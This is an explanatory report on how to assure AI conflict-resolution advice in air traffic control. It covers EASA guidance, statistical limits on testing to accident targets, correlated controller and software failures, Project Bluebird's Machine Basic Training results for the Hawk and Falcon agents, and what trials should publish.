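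Further tests check whether small disturbances, such as noise in the radar data, change the advice. The developer also tests unusual situations at the edge of the domain, situations outside it, and inputs designed to make the model fail.

In service, the system has to detect when it is outside its domain and respond safely. A recommender could stop giving advice, but it must show the controller that it has stopped, or the empty screen will look like a sector without conflicts. Detecting a wind above the limit is simple, but a check like this cannot reveal missing information, such as a descent the controller has cleared but not yet entered.

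EASA expects the developer to decide before launch which data to record and what results would show that a design assumption no longer holds. For example, a new airway might produce crossing angles that were rare in the training data. An agency could apply the same method to its controllers by planting errors in simulator sessions every three months and investigating whenever they catch fewer than 85% of the errors.

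These methods are still immature. EASA's guidance therefore initially excludes machine learning from software that needs either of the two strictest assurance levels, and excludes models that keep learning in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA saying that its 2025 proposal also limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out continuous learning in safety-related systems.

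### What testing can establish

The best-known European safety target for air traffic management is a maximum tolerable rate of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. EUROCONTROL set it in 2001 for accidents to commercial aircraft that air traffic management directly causes, meaning those that would not have happened without an air traffic management event. *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* bases such a target on the historical accident rate, the share of accidents with a direct air traffic contribution, and the expected number of flight hours.

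According to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, European states and air traffic agencies use the figure to set their own targets. The figure covers the whole of air traffic management, so it can't be used directly as the limit for a recommender. *TLS Apportionment Method*, another Eurocontrol document, says the risk has to be divided among functions or sub-systems. One scheme, in *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment*, assumes 100 hazards for each air traffic unit. If each hazard had an equal share of the risk, unsafe advice from a recommender, counted as one hazard, would be allowed to contribute to at most 1.55 accidents per 10 billion flight hours.

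The 3/*n* rule mentioned in connection with SMART shows how much testing these targets would require. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of having none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 5% gives *r* = ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below the overall target therefore takes

3 / (1.55 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 194 million flight hours

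without an accident. A region with 20 million flight hours a year would need almost ten years. For the recommender's one-hundredth share it would need almost a thousand.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the probability of seeing no failures would be at most 5% (*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, 2019). The test is also hard for a good system to pass. A system that exactly met the target would have only a 5% chance of completing 194 million hours without an accident, and even one ten times as safe would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

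Testing many copies at once still takes too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They also tried predicting reliability from how quickly a program's failure rate falls as developers remove bugs. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to meet the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

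Butler and Finelli found one partial exception, software that receives inputs rarely but that developers can test quickly. A conflict recommender partly fits this description. If a sector produces six advisories an hour, testing 30,000 in real time would take 5,000 hours, but a simulator running 1,000 times faster could do it in five. The simulated traffic still has to resemble real traffic, and nobody can speed up the controller. To show directly that a controller using the software lets through fewer than 1 unsafe advisory in 100,000, an agency would need to observe 300,000 advisories without a miss, which would take 50,000 hours of controllers' time.

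Self-driving car developers have the same problem, and *CUBICS* (2026) calls counting miles driven an impractical way to show that catastrophic accidents are rare. Many researchers in that field use Bayesian methods, which combine test results with earlier reasons for confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that these methods could reduce testing to a feasible amount if the assessor is already fairly confident.

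The result depends heavily on the assessor's initial beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a tool's rate of unsafe advice is no more than 1 in 100,000, and the tool then gives 5,000 advisories with no unsafe ones. If the only alternative the assessor considers is a rate of 1 in 1,000, their confidence rises to more than 99.9%, because a tool that bad would almost certainly have given unsafe advice by then. If the alternative is 2 in 100,000, their confidence stays at about 90%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* uses a conservative version of this calculation, which takes the possible initial beliefs that lead to the least final confidence. This guards against wishful thinking, but the assessor then needs strong evidence from elsewhere.

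### When the person and the software fail together

An agency could save most of those 50,000 hours by measuring the failure rates of the software and the controller separately and multiplying them. Suppose the software gives unsafe advice once in 10,000 advisories and the controller misses 10% of it. If the two fail independently, unsafe advice gets through once in 100,000 advisories.

But suppose a fifth of the unsafe advisories come from bad data that also misleads the controller. An aircraft might report the wrong altitude, for example, which both the software and the radar screen then use. The controller misses all of these cases and 10% of the others, so the rate is

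(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) / 10,000 = 2.8 in 100,000

This is almost three times the first estimate, although neither the software's error rate nor the controller's skill at spotting ordinary errors has changed.

| Share of unsafe advice caused by shared bad data | Controller misses 10% of the rest | Controller misses 5% of the rest | Controller misses none of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
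| One fifth | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| One half | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

If one fifth of the software's errors come from bad data that also misleads the controller, training that halves the controller's ordinary misses reduces the rate of uncaught errors only from 2.8 to 2.4. Eliminating the bad data would reduce it to 0.8. An agency that knows only the controller's average catch rate might therefore spend its money on training instead of on fixing the data.

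Multiplying gives the right answer only if the controller's 10% comes from a fair sample of the unsafe advice that occurs in service. A simulator session in which the radar screen is always correct leaves out the cases where bad radar data misleads both the software and the controller. Multiplying can also give the wrong answer in heavy traffic if the software makes more errors when the controller has less time to check.

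Engineers have met this problem in systems that run several separately written programs and compare their answers. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot assume the programs fail independently, and that experiments cannot establish it at the level of reliability life-critical systems need. EASA asks developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the supposedly independent parts are uncorrelated. It would make sense to check the controller in the same way, by listing every data source the controller and the software share and planting an error in each.

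Even 2.8 in 100,000 is far from the accident target. If controllers receive one advisory for every five flight hours, 5.6 unsafe advisories will get through per million flight hours. The recommender stays within its one-hundredth share of the target only if no more than about 1 in 36,000 of these unsafe advisories leads to an accident. Many unsafe instructions cause no harm because the aircraft happen to miss each other, or because the controller notices the mistake later. But the agency needs evidence for these effects too, and it may not count the collision-avoidance equipment on board.

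### Machine Basic Training

Project Bluebird has tested its agents with the examinations that NATS gives trainee controllers. Over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, Carvell and colleagues adapted the trainees' five-month "Area Basic" course into a test called Machine Basic Training. Human trainees take classes and complete about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, where a member of staff plays the pilots. The course is based on UK regulations, and for their test the team selected the 39 objectives that instructors assess in practical work.

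An agent can practise on versions of the 30 or so training exercises as often as its developers like. The examination uses three other simulations, each thirty minutes long. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and marks each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and grades each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and the assessor may forgive a small, isolated error but not a pattern of them.

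The researchers first checked whether Bluebird's simulator reproduced the college's exercises by replaying trainees' instructions and comparing the flight paths. Average errors in the three examinations were at most 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and 37 feet vertically. In the worst examination, about 8% of aircraft exceeded the limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet, and the team checked by hand that these aircraft neither created nor removed a conflict.

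They also tested whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 half-hour scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings. Kendall's W, a related measure of agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. Both were well above what random marks would produce, and instructors were about as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees. Still, a correlation of 0.59 reflects considerable disagreement, which is a reason to use several reports and an assessor rather than one instructor's mark.

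| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. In January, Hawk, the rule-based agent, failed three times to get aircraft to their agreed exit levels, and one miss was large enough to affect two sectors above. Its developers then made it identify conflicts earlier and put aircraft in position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed level.

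Hawk's failures in safety show why expert marking is useful. The agent kept aircraft separated throughout, so it would have received full marks on a test that counted only losses of separation. But the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart. Falcon, the optimiser, failed for much the same reason.

Ninety minutes without a loss of separation provides almost no information about how often one would occur. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as two an hour. Machine Basic Training therefore tests whether an agent works by a sound method, and the agency has to estimate the failure rate another way.

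Hawk's improvement would be stronger evidence if the August examination used new exercises. The paper's phrase "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents" suggests that both rounds used the same three. Hawk's developers had read detailed reports on the first round, so they could have corrected faults that matter mainly in those exercises, even if they never saw the exercises themselves. EASA warns that changing a model in response to test results may require a new test set. Bluebird plans to release an open sector with automatically generated scenarios, which would make new tests easier to produce. Kent and colleagues also intend to use Machine Basic Training for their agent, Mallard.

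The examination also leaves out much of a controller's job. The college assesses six competencies, but the agents are exempt from two, communication and human factors. They send instructions as text commands, can send several at once, and do not have to check a pilot's readback. Agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance, so an agent never has to call a colleague to negotiate a different level. For human trainees, the course is only the first stage of training.

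More importantly for a recommender, no controller worked with Hawk or Falcon. The agents ran the sector alone, so their grades are evidence about automatic control rather than advice. An agent that passed might give advice too late for a controller to judge it, and one that failed might be useful to a controller who knew its weaknesses. The same exercises could test controllers and agents together. Some trainees would work with Hawk's advice, including some planted errors, and others would work without it. Instructors would grade how well each trainee ran the sector, without being told who had help.

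### Trials with and without a controller

An agency can learn how the software performs in real conditions by running it on live data and recording its advice without showing it to controllers. At 1,000 advisories a day, the software would produce 30,000 in a month. If reviewers found none of them unsafe, that would be enough to support a limit of 1 unsafe advisory in 10,000. Reviewers would have to judge every advisory, probably by using software to check them all and having experts examine the doubtful ones.

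It is difficult to judge a recommendation that the controller did not follow. If the software recommends a climb and the controller turns the aircraft instead, nobody sees what the climb would have led to. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with self-driving cars. A safe outcome after a car brakes does not prove that it needed to brake, so analysts have to use data recorded beforehand to estimate what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on their model. Silent running also provides no evidence about complacency, because controllers cannot rely on advice they never see.

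Simulation with planted failures provides that evidence, but the most realistic version, in which each controller sees only one failure, yields the least data. Suppose 50 controllers each see one unsafe advisory after several hours of good ones, and five accept it. The miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 22%. If each controller sees four and they accept 20 of the 200, the interval narrows to about 6% to 15%. But controllers may start looking for errors after the first one, so the agency should report results for each controller's first failure separately. It also needs a comparison group without the software, and some cases in which the radar screen is wrong too.

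In a staged release, controllers use the tool on live traffic, first in a few quiet sectors and then more widely. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", which limits exposure at first and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next. The early stages support only modest claims. If a tool gives 100 advisories a day for 30 days and none is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe advisories could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a second stage with 1,000 advisories a day would produce about one unsafe advisory a day.

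Evidence from one stage counts fully towards the next only if the next is no more dangerous. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) has the assessor state how confident they are that the failure rate will be no higher in the new conditions than in the old. One of its examples is a vehicle that moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer on the same roads. An agency that goes from quiet nights to summer afternoons is instead moving to less favourable conditions, so it should give its earlier record less weight.

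Override logs record how people treat the advice in service. They include the errors controllers caught but not the ones they missed, which is their main weakness as safety evidence. If a log shows 90 justified rejections, the controllers may have missed 10 unsafe advisories or 900. Reviewers therefore have to examine a sample of accepted advisories too. If 1 advisory in 10,000 is unsafe, a small random sample will probably contain none, so reviewers should concentrate on cases where aircraft later passed unusually close or the controller had to issue a correction.

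The log must also separate needless rejections from unsafe acceptances. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would lose this distinction. They found that analysts who have only the combined count can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

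### What a trial should publish

Anyone judging the software and the controller together needs more than an acceptance rate. A trial should publish at least:

- how many advisories the software gave, and how many conflicts it missed or left without a solution
- how many advisories were unsafe, according to experts who did not know whether the controller had accepted them
- how many unsafe advisories controllers accepted and how many sound ones they rejected
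- how long controllers took to respond, including the slowest 5%
- how close aircraft came to each other, with and without the tool
- how long controllers took to recover when the tool failed in heavy traffic
- how often the tool was outside its operating domain, and how often it detected this
- which software version produced each result

Evaluators should break down the results by traffic level. If controllers catch 95% of unsafe advisories in quiet traffic and 70% in busy traffic, and four fifths of the unsafe advisories occur in quiet traffic, they catch 90% overall. An agency that relied on that average but used the tool mainly at peak times would have nearly three times as many misses as it expected.

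Each rate needs a case count and a confidence interval, since "no unsafe advisories accepted" means little if the trial included only six unsafe advisories. The agency should also publish its pass criteria before the trial starts. Otherwise it could see a catch rate of 82% and then set the pass mark at 80%.
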